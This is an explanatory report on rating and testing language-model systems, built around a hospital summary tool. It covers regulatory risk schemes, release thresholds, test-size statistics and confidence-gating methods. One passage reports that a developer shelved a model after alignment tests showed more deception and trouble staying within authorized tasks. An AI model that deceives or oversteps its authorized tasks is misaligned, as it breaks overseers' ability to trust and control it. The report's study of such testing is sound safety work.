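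- **Purpose** is what the model is for. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier.

A model's exposure and purpose together determine its materiality, and its overall rating reflects its inherent risk in light of that materiality. There is no matrix or formula. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to record the model and monitor the model's performance and any change in circumstances. A model that is highly material because of either its exposure or its purpose warrants more rigorous oversight.

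Banks normally validate a model before first using it, which means checking that it performs as expected and identifying its limitations. Under SR 26-2, an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. This is reasonable when waiting would also do harm, for example during a new wave of fraud. But the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so a bank could easily keep using a model that was never fully validated.

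SR 26-2 is also a weak constraint. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. Many uses of language models would fit the guidance poorly even without the footnote, because it defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and a draft letter to a customer isn't an estimate. If a bank built a separate statistical model to score a language model's answers for confidence-based gating, the guidance would probably cover the scoring model even though it excludes the language model.

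American Banker agrees that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems. This view has some support, since the US Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though regulators had issued it as guidance.

Regulators have taken only a first step toward filling the gap. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they planned in April to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, but such a request only collects views and sets no expectations. In October, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) still cited the exclusion as an example of how the models' rapid evolution makes it hard to define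 stable validation standards.

### One hospital tool under both schemes

The hospital summary tool from the earlier assurance case falls outside both schemes, because the FDA framework covers drug regulation and SR 26-2 covers banks and excludes generative AI. A hospital could still borrow either method. As before, a conventional program checks drugs and doses against the prescribing record, and a pharmacist reviews the drafts that the confidence gate holds back. Suppose the other 70% go out unread.

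Under the FDA scheme, the question might be what the family doctor needs to know to continue treatment safely. Influence is high, because in most cases the model's draft determines everything except drugs and doses. Consequence is also high, because the family doctor might restart a blood thinner if the summary left out that it had caused bleeding. The model risk is therefore high.

Under the bank scheme, the inherent risk is high because language models are complex and patient notes are often incomplete or contradictory. Exposure depends on how many patients the tool covers. Patient safety is a hospital's nearest equivalent to a bank's financial risk, so the tool's purpose alone would make it highly material. The tool gets a high rating under this scheme too, but changes affect the rating differently in each scheme.

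| Change | FDA scheme | Bank scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist checks every draft against the record | Influence falls to low, and model risk to medium | Exposure may fall; inherent risk and purpose stay the same |
| The hospital expands the tool from one ward to all wards | No change | Exposure rises |
| A simple template program replaces the language model | No change | Inherent risk falls, and the program may not count as a model at all |
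| Staff need the tool before testing is complete | The decision on adequacy comes after the evidence | The hospital may use it early under added controls |

The third row follows from the FDA's definition of model risk, which covers the harm that wrong output could cause and excludes risk intrinsic to the model. The FDA also grades a single type of decision, so the grade is the same for 10 patients or 10,000. A hospital could sensibly use the FDA's idea of influence to decide how much review the tool needs, and the banks' idea of exposure to decide how quickly to expand it.

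Under SR 26-2, banks should also consider risks that several models share. If the pharmacist's checking software ran on the same language model as the summary tool, both might miss the same error. The pharmacist's check would then be less independent than a low grade for influence implies.

Changing the gate would not change the rating under either scheme. If the hospital lowered the threshold so that 90% of drafts went out unread instead of 70%, influence would still be rated "high", although many more errors could reach patients. A rating can show that the gate needs testing, but it is too coarse to help choose the threshold.

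### From a grade to a pass mark

The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office goes further in *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model that sets default numerical limits for each of four risk tiers. A service must pause if it fails to meet the limits for its tier.

| Tier | Example | Minimum task accuracy | Maximum rate of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
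| R1, low | Internal lookups | 70% | 10% |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants | 85% | 5% |
| R3, high | Sorting benefits claims | 92% | 2% |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences | 95% | 1% |

The hospital tool would probably belong in R4, where it would also need an external audit and a new certification every quarter. If the supplier changed the underlying model, the hospital would have to stop the service until it had tested the new version.

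These limits are much easier to check than a demand for "stricter" criteria, but they are a poor substitute for a target based on harm. A tool with 95% accuracy could make a dangerous medication error in 1 summary out of 50, ten times the rate that the hospital's assurance case allowed. The limit on unsupported claims doesn't cover omissions, such as a drug missing from the summary.

R4 also requires services to report a confidence interval for accuracy, but the interval's lower end doesn't have to be above 95%. A tool that got 95 out of 100 test cases right would meet the limit, although its 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%.

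Results also depend on what the organization tests. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model alone scored 90%, which is too low for R3. Together with its gate and reviewers, it scored 96.4%, which is enough for R4. The CDDO defines task accuracy as correct outputs on a held-out test set, and either figure could fit that definition.

The scheme also gives teams a reason to choose a low tier. Some standard R1 and R2 uses can go ahead without special board review, while every R3 or R4 use needs a departmental board's approval. The product owner, who is often under pressure to launch, is accountable for choosing the tier. The FDA reduces this problem by encouraging companies to discuss the rating with the agency before they begin testing.

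### Developers' release thresholds

AI developers also rate their models before release, but they rate what a model could do in anyone's hands, whereas the FDA and bank schemes rate a particular use. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs sufficient safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. The company's leadership decides, with advice from an internal safety group.

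In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. These are failures of behavior, so a threshold for dangerous capabilities would not necessarily have caught them.

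The decision is good evidence that a developer's standards can stop a release, since delaying a flagship model is expensive. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so the case doesn't show whether the standard was strict enough.

A hospital must rate and test its own system rather than rely on the developer's decision to release the model. The developer's tests rule out some models, but a model could pass every test for deception and dangerous capabilities and still leave important drugs out of patient summaries.

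### Automated go or no-go rules

Developers may change a system every day, and no review board can meet that often. The automated quality gate described earlier solves this by checking each new version against five measures. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao proposes a more ambitious approach that combines evidence about a system's parts into claims about the whole.

In this proposal, each safety claim is a machine-readable record containing the property tested, the metric, the result, the conditions and a link to the evidence. A digital fingerprint ties the record to the exact file the team tested, so an old result can't be mistaken for a test of a new model. The pipeline blocks a release if its records don't satisfy the safety policy.

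Zhao illustrates the proposal with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and the team adds 2,000 from a source with an accuracy of 80%. The pipeline calculates a new accuracy for the collection:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

After release, a monitoring program checks a sample of 1,000 answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the program alerts the engineers. Because the rate is also above 4%, the pipeline automatically restores the previous version.

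These invented numbers illustrate several weaknesses in automatic rules. The 92% is correct for the collection, but it predicts answer quality only if users draw on all the documents equally. If half of their questions concerned the new documents, the relevant figure would be 87.5%.

The measured error rate used to decide whether to restore the old version is also uncertain. With 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%, so the true rate is very probably above 3% but might not be above 4%. The automated fact-checker can also make mistakes. If it caught every error but wrongly flagged 3% of correct answers, a true error rate of 2% would appear as 4.9%.

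Restoring the old version might not help anyway. Zhao supposes that errors rose because users had started asking about topics the documents covered poorly. The old version would get the same questions.

Zhao accepts that some qualities are hard to measure and suggests that the policy could also require a signed expert review. This division of work seems right, because software can check the same conditions on every release, but people have to decide which errors are tolerable and whether the conditions still fit the use.

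### Shifts in responses as a warning

Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose a risk signal that needs no access to a model's inner workings. They run the same prompt many times in separate sessions and group answers with the same meaning to see how often the model gives each one. Then they vary the wording or context and measure how much these proportions change.

One of their measures is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the proportions:

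D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i before the change, and qᵢ is its share after. If a model always rated a borrower "medium risk", and after a change in wording rated the borrower "medium" 70% of the time and "high" 30%, the distance would be 0.3.

Researchers tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of income, which was medium risk under the prompt's rules. They used five wordings of the prompt, with 100 runs at each of three randomness settings. The results depended strongly on the wording, and under some wordings the model often rated the borrower as high risk. Asking it to review the calculation wasn't enough to fix this, and extra instructions sometimes made the results worse.

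The results also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. With one prompt wording, the model sometimes began with "high risk" and corrected itself later in the reply. These answers were wrong if only the first label counted, but every answer to that prompt was correct when the whole reply was considered. Software that read only the first line would have passed on the wrong rating.

The same method can measure whether a control works, which could help a bank that relies on added controls before validation is complete. In a music recommendation test, the model named one Pink Floyd album as the best ever in 82% to 90% of runs. Adding a dislike of that album to the prompt reduced the share to between 0% and 4%, a relative reduction of at least 95%.

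Detecting a shift in responses can't replace measuring reliability. A summary tool that always left out allergies would show no shift, and a tool that had just improved might show a large one. Repeated runs on one borrower also provide no evidence about other borrowers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that a change isn't necessarily bad and that rare responses may never appear in the sample. A shift is most useful as a reason to test again. A hospital could run the same patient notes through the tool every week and investigate any change in the summaries, since the supplier might have altered the model.

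### The objection to risk matrices

The standard criticism of risk ratings is that people treat grades as measurements. Grades are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them, so grade 4 is worse than grade 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Many organizations nevertheless multiply a likelihood grade by a severity grade and rank risks by the result.

Suppose each step on both five-point scales means a tenfold increase. A fatal dosing error has a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 and a harm of 10,000 units. A missed appointment has a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 and a harm of 10 units.

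| Error | Likelihood grade | Severity grade | Product of grades | Expected harm per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal dosing error | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Missed appointment | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the grades ranks the missed appointment first, although its expected harm is a tenth as large. Adding the grades would give the right order on these scales, because each step multiplies the risk by the same factor, but few organizations define their scales this carefully.

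In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that matrices can mislead even when no scores are multiplied. They put very different risks in the same cell and can give a higher grade to a smaller risk. Cox found that they can be worse than ranking risks at random when severe events are rare, which is common in safety work.

For example, suppose that likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 is graded "high", and that the two always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk as medium if one grade is high, and as low if neither is. A risk that scores 0.375 on both scales is rated low, with an expected harm of 0.14, while a risk that scores 0.10 and 0.65 is rated medium, with an expected harm of 0.065. Every medium risk here has a smaller expected harm than every low one.

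Neither the FDA framework nor SR 26-2 multiplies grades, so the criticism of multiplication doesn't apply to them. Under SR 26-2, high exposure or high purpose is enough for stricter oversight, which requires no arithmetic. Cox's broader criticism still applies to the FDA matrix, because it has only a few grades and leaves their boundaries to judgement. Two careful assessors could therefore rate the same tool differently.

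Defenders of ratings can reply that nobody knows the true probabilities at the start of a project, and that the rating only determines how much effort goes into finding them out. A rating that is too high then leads to some unnecessary testing, which is tolerable, but one that is too low is more serious because it can prevent the test that would have revealed the mistake. Any use that could cause serious harm should therefore get a thorough test, however unlikely the harm seems or however little influence the model appears to have.

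This reply works for deciding what to test but not what to release. By release, the organization has test results and can compare the measured rate of harmful errors with a limit it set in advance. A high rating for the hospital tool is a good reason to require a test on the hospital's own records, but the decision to release it should depend on how many harmful errors the test finds.

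## The mathematics of test sizes and confidence thresholds

A hospital that decides whether to release a language model system by counting its harmful errors needs a large enough test, because a small test will often find none even if the system is dangerous. The hospital also needs a confidence threshold to decide which outputs a person reviews, and it may want a guaranteed limit on the error rate among the rest. Fairly simple mathematics can provide the test size, the threshold and the limit, but only under assumptions that may not hold in a working hospital.

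### How many clean cases a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and that the cases in a test are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 100 cases has a 37% chance of a clean record on 100 cases. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a tester finds the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

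(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of n cases would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

At 95% confidence, the number of test cases needed, all without failures, is about 3 divided by the claimed maximum failure rate. A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 needs 2,995 cases, and a claim of at most one in 10,000 needs roughly 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the first claim would need 4,603 cases.

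Many safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. One has 313 prompts, and a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving none on that set. Even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to support a claim that a model's rate of harmful answers is below one in 1,000. Small tests can still support weaker claims. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174, and a developer could publish that bound without further testing.

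As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the standard lower bound on the failure rate stays at zero until a failure appears. Testing 3,000 cases without a failure therefore can't establish whether the system is flawless or fails once in 5,000 cases.

### What one failure does to the bound

When a test does find failures, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson method. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance. For one failure, that means adding the chance of no failures to the chance of exactly one:

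(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.74/n

One failure in 3,000 cases moves the upper bound from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. To get back to one in 1,000, the test would need about 1,700 more cases.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 63,000 |
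| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 | 170,000 |

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest cases, but it also rejects many good systems. If the target is one failure in 1,000 cases, a system that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases. Allowing one failure in 4,700 cases lowers that system's chance of rejection to about 8%. For most organizations, the larger test is probably worth the extra work.

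The testers must choose the plan before they start. Suppose they run the 3,000-case test, find one failure, and only then extend it to 4,700 cases. A system exactly at the limit now has a second opportunity to pass, so its total chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by trial and error, recommends testing in stages and continuing only while success still looks feasible. This can save a lot of testing, but it requires a bound designed for repeated looks at the data.

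Test cases from a hospital can easily depend on one another. If 3,000 summaries came from 300 patients, and an oddity in a patient's record made all ten of that patient's summaries fail together, the test would contain only 300 independent cases. A test with no failures would support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 100.

The failure count also depends on who or what marks the answers. If an automated judge missed one failure in five, finding no failures in 3,000 cases would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 800. If the same judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 200, a flawless system would appear to have about 15 failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes comparing the failure rate the judge reports with a cut-off that allows for the judge's own errors. For rare and serious failures, a hospital should also have people check every flagged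 case and a sample of the rest.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

The figure of 115,000 years of operation to test an aircraft system is part of an argument engineers made in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

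Fixing faults during testing doesn't help much. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and the remaining faults would appear so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running.

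There is an exception for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

test time = R × K × t / P

where R is the time to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour of real use, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted chance of failure. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so the answer is more than a million years. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, it is 16 days.

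Language models that process documents are closer to this exception than to flight control. A hospital might produce 100 summaries a day, and a computer could generate 30,000 test summaries fairly quickly. But at ten minutes each, a pharmacist would need 5,000 hours to check them, or almost three years of full-time work. Checking enough summaries to support a claim of one in 1,000 would take 500 hours, which a large hospital could manage.

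Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing now let engineers simulate very long tests, so doubts about the test equipment and the answer checker had become more important. If there is a 2% chance that the answer key is wrong about an entire class of errors, marking more cases with that key can't remove the doubt.

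They also rejected a common reading of their work, that software can never be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and every claim has its own level of confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one.

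### Counting evidence from before the test

The bounds so far use only the test results. Bayesian methods also use what assessors believed before the test, and update that belief as results come in. In these methods, confidence is a degree of belief about the system.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, if there is no prior evidence about a system's reliability, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. The formula also works approximately for cases instead of hours, so after 3,000 summaries without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will have none is only about 75%.

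Good prior evidence improves these odds, but assessors can rarely describe their beliefs in full. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description, such as 90% confidence that the system meets an engineering goal of one failure in 10,000. It then uses the least favorable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. Salako and Zhao (2022) give a theorem for this calculation in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

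Call the required limit b, the stricter engineering goal ε, and the prior confidence in that goal θ. If the system meets the goal, the least favorable possibility is that it only just does, with a failure rate of ε. If it doesn't, the least favorable possibility is that it only just misses the required limit, since it would then be hardest to catch. After n clean cases, the lowest justified confidence that the system meets the limit is:

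θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The number of clean cases needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ when the limit is one in 1,000 and the goal is one in 10,000.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the assessors are 90% confident before testing, the prior evidence replaces more than two-thirds of the 3,000 cases. At 95%, they don't need a test, because they have already assumed the conclusion. At 50%, they need slightly more cases than the rule of three requires, because they always assume the worst.

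If a failure occurs during the test, many more cases are needed. The failure might have come from a system that meets the goal or one that misses it, and the worst case again depends on which failure rates assessors rule out. If they rule out rates below one in 100,000 as unachievable, one failure raises the requirement at 90% prior confidence from 830 cases to about 5,400, which is more than the 4,700 needed with no prior evidence.

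In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the lowest justified chance that the next batch of cases will all be clean, a related measure that may be more useful to a hospital. If assessors have 90% prior confidence in the same goal and then see 3,000 clean cases, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean is at least 89%, compared with 75% if they started with no evidence.

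The result then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Researchers developed much of this work for self-driving cars, where the required road tests are too long to carry out. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, strengthen the evidence with knowledge from before the road tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting from the share of similar past systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults.

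Language models have little history of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly such a history builds confidence, even in good conditions. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful hospital tools would justify 92% confidence in the eleventh, but only if it resembled the others. A new underlying model could make past success largely irrelevant. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly requires that the tests behind a reliability claim use the same software version.

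Bayesian assessments can also be extremely optimistic if they assume that tests are independent, as Salako and Zhao found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. When successes tend to follow successes, even a poor system can pass many tests in a row. Their work on correlated tests includes cases where a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some, because the failures show that the test could produce them.

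System design can also make up for limited testing. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes an approach in which the structure of a system lets engineers calculate their confidence with simple arithmetic. Suppose tests show that the hospital's model, gate and pharmacists produce a wrong dose in at most one summary in 500, and a separate program compares every dose with the prescribing record. Engineers are 99% sure that this program is free of faults. If it is, it stops every wrong dose. If it isn't, the worst assumption is that it stops none. The chance that a summary goes out with a wrong dose is then at most:

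1/500 × 1/100 = 1/50,000

Showing this by testing alone would take 150,000 clean cases. The figure is partly a degree of belief, so if the program does have a fault, the rate could still be one in 500. The calculation also applies only to errors the program can check, not a missing diagnosis.

### Where to set the threshold for each case

A test of the whole system doesn't determine which outputs should go to a reviewer. If the hospital can put a price on errors and reviews, Chow's rule gives the cheapest threshold. Allahyar and colleagues cite C. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejected inputs for their own rule on when to defer to a person.

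Suppose a review costs $20, an error costs $1,000 and reviewers are always right. Let c be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − c) × $1,000, while sending it to review costs $20. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − c) × 1,000 < 20, which means c > 0.98

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

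Real reviewers make mistakes. If they are right in 95% of cases, a review costs $20 plus a 5% chance of a $1,000 error, or $70 in total. The threshold falls:

(1 − c) × 1,000 < 20 + 0.05 × 1,000, which means c > 0.93

With imperfect reviewers, the threshold is their success rate minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If an error cost $100,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would rise from 0.93 to only 0.9498. It can never exceed the reviewers' success rate of 0.95, because the hospital would gain nothing by sending an answer to people who are more likely than the model to get it wrong. When errors are very harmful, better reviewers may therefore help more than a stricter gate.

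The rule also implies that worse reviewers should see fewer cases. If reviewers succeeded 80% of the time, the threshold would be 0.78. That threshold minimizes the cost, but a hospital in that position should probably fix its review process before it releases anything.

The threshold can differ for each answer when some errors cost more than others. In an audit for kidney injury, a wrong "no injury" might cost $10,000 and a wrong "injury" only $200. If reviews cost $20 each and are always correct, the gate should accept "no injury" when its probability is above 0.998 and "injury" when its probability is above 0.90. Allahyar and colleagues also give a formula for choosing between the two answers when no reviewer is available. At these costs, the system should answer "injury" whenever the probability of injury is at least 200/(200 + 10,000), or about 2%.

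Chow's rule depends on the accuracy of answers near the threshold, which can differ greatly from the average for all accepted answers. On one benchmark, Allahyar and colleagues report that 67.9% of their model's answers scored at least 0.8, and 95.0% of those were right. 56.0% scored at least 0.9, and 97.4% of those were right. So only about 84% of the answers between 0.8 and 0.9 were right. A manager who saw 95% accuracy at a threshold of 0.8 might conclude that the gate was as good as the reviewers, even though it accepted many answers that the reviewers would have handled better.

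The following table applies the $20 and $1,000 costs to 1,000 answers with these benchmark results, assuming reviewers are right 95% of the time no matter which answers the gate sends them.

| Rule | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Errors by reviewers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 185 | 0 | $185,000 |
| Accept at 0.7 or above | 761 | 61 | 12 | $77,600 |
| Accept at 0.8 or above | 679 | 34 | 16 | $56,400 |
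| Accept at 0.9 or above | 560 | 15 | 22 | $45,400 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | $70,000 |

Using a threshold of 0.7 costs more than reviewing everything, even though 92% of the accepted answers are right. The best of these options is 0.9, which is the closest to Chow's threshold of 0.93.

All of this requires good calibration. If answers that score 0.93 are right only 85% of the time, the gate will accept answers it should have sent to review. The rule also doesn't limit the error rate, because it only minimizes average cost. If many answers score just above the threshold, close to 7% of the accepted answers could be wrong, and some hospitals would find that unacceptable even at the lowest average cost.

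### Limiting the error rate among accepted cases

An organization that needs a limit on selective risk can set its threshold from labeled cases (those where people have already established whether the model was right). The confidence scores then only have to rank answers well enough for some threshold to meet the limit, even if they are poorly calibrated.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, propose a method based on confidence intervals. It has four steps:

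1. Run the model on a calibration set of labeled cases, and record each answer's score and whether it was right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping its bound within the target. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

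Suppose a hospital has 1,000 calibration cases and wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. It picks five candidate thresholds before looking at the results. Any of them could pass by luck, so the hospital divides the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound by five and calculates the bound on each threshold's error rate at 99% confidence. The chance that any of the five bounds is wrong is then at most 5%.

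| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.97 | 550 | 12 | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 62 | 6.9% | 9.1% |

The hospital should choose 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 also had an error rate below 5% in the sample, but its true rate could plausibly be above the target.

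These bounds use the Clopper–Pearson formula. Dong and Shinnou also offer the simpler Hoeffding bound, which adds a margin that depends only on the confidence level and the number of accepted cases. For 700 cases, that margin is 5.7 percentage points, so no threshold in the table would qualify under the Hoeffding bound.

The rule of three limits this method as well. With a single candidate threshold and no errors among the accepted answers, a 5% target requires 59 accepted calibration cases, a 1% target requires 299, and a target of one in 1,000 requires almost 3,000. Many organizations can therefore feasibly build language-model gates with a proven error rate of a few percent, but proving very low rates takes as many cases here as in any other test.

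Dong and Shinnou tried the method on seven fairly small language models. They randomly split each of two question sets into calibration and test halves, repeating this 100 times. One version of Meta's LLaMA got 27.1% of the multiple-choice questions wrong. With a target error rate of 5%, the gate based on Clopper–Pearson bounds accepted 39% of the model's answers, and 4.1% of those were wrong.

The results were worse when few calibration sets passed. For Vicuna-13B, the method found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 divisions, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. This isn't necessarily a breach of the guarantee, because reporting "unattainable" counts as a success. When a target is almost out of reach, the calibration sets that pass tend to be those that understate the model's error rate by chance.

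However, the experiments also depart from the proof, which requires a fixed list of thresholds and divides the permitted error among them. The experiments tried every score in the calibration set without dividing the error. Dong and Shinnou justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which starts with the strictest threshold, moves toward looser ones and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm continues after failures and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, which raises the chance that a threshold passes by luck. A hospital should use the version in the proof, and simulations with a known error rate could show how much the departure matters.

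### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

Learn then Test is a more general method from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. It assumes that each candidate setting has too high an error rate, and accepts the setting only if the calibration data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. A correction for the number of candidates keeps the chance of accepting any bad setting below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The version of the confidence-interval method that has a proof follows the same logic.

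*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to prompts instead of thresholds. In its example, a company combines five sets of instructions with five sample conversations to make 25 candidate prompts. The company wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of outputs will stay below a toxicity limit. The method returns every prompt that meets this requirement, if any do. The company can then use the same data to choose the most helpful one without losing the guarantee, because it covers all the prompts returned.

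Conformal risk control gives a guarantee about the average. It works when loosening the threshold can only increase the loss. The share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong has this property, since accepting more answers can never reduce it. With n calibration cases, the rule is to use the loosest threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

For 1,000 cases and a target of 2%, the gate may accept up to 19 errors. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next case being an error.

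This target limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all cases, so it does not directly limit selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the gate accepts 70% of cases, a 2% target allows about 2.9% of accepted answers to be wrong. If it accepts only 10%, the same target allows 20% to be wrong.

Selective risk can go up or down as the threshold loosens, because each additional correct answer lowers the error rate and each additional wrong answer raises it, so standard conformal risk control doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues turn selective risk into a running score. With a target of 20%, every accepted correct answer subtracts 0.2 and every accepted error adds 0.8, so four correct answers offset one error. The target is met if the expected score is zero or less. In a small sample, the score can fall below the required level by chance, and a method that picks the loosest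 passing threshold will tend to pick one where this has happened. For this reason, the existing method slightly exceeded its target in their artificial example.

Their remedy starts from a stricter threshold with a known safety margin, then loosens it to accept a limited number of additional calibration cases. The limit can be tight. If the starting threshold accepts half of all cases with a 3% error rate and the target is 5%, the more permissive version of their method can add at most seven cases out of 1,000 calibration cases. If the margin isn't known, the hospital must establish it on separate data.

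### What the guarantee covers

These methods offer different kinds of promise, and a supplier who says only that a gate "guarantees 95% accuracy" could mean either of them.

| Method | What stays within the target | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-interval method, Learn then Test | The true error rate of the chosen setting | For at least 95% of possible calibration sets, counting those that return no setting |
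| Conformal risk control | The share of cases that are accepted and wrong | On average over calibration sets and future cases |
| Wang and colleagues | The error rate among accepted cases | On average over calibration sets and future cases, given a valid safety margin |

A hospital that calibrates once and uses the gate for a year should prefer the kind of guarantee in the first row. A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets can fail for the one set the hospital has. Conformal risk control, which gives this average guarantee, makes more sense for an organization that recalibrates often or runs many gates, and can accept some bad results if better ones offset them.

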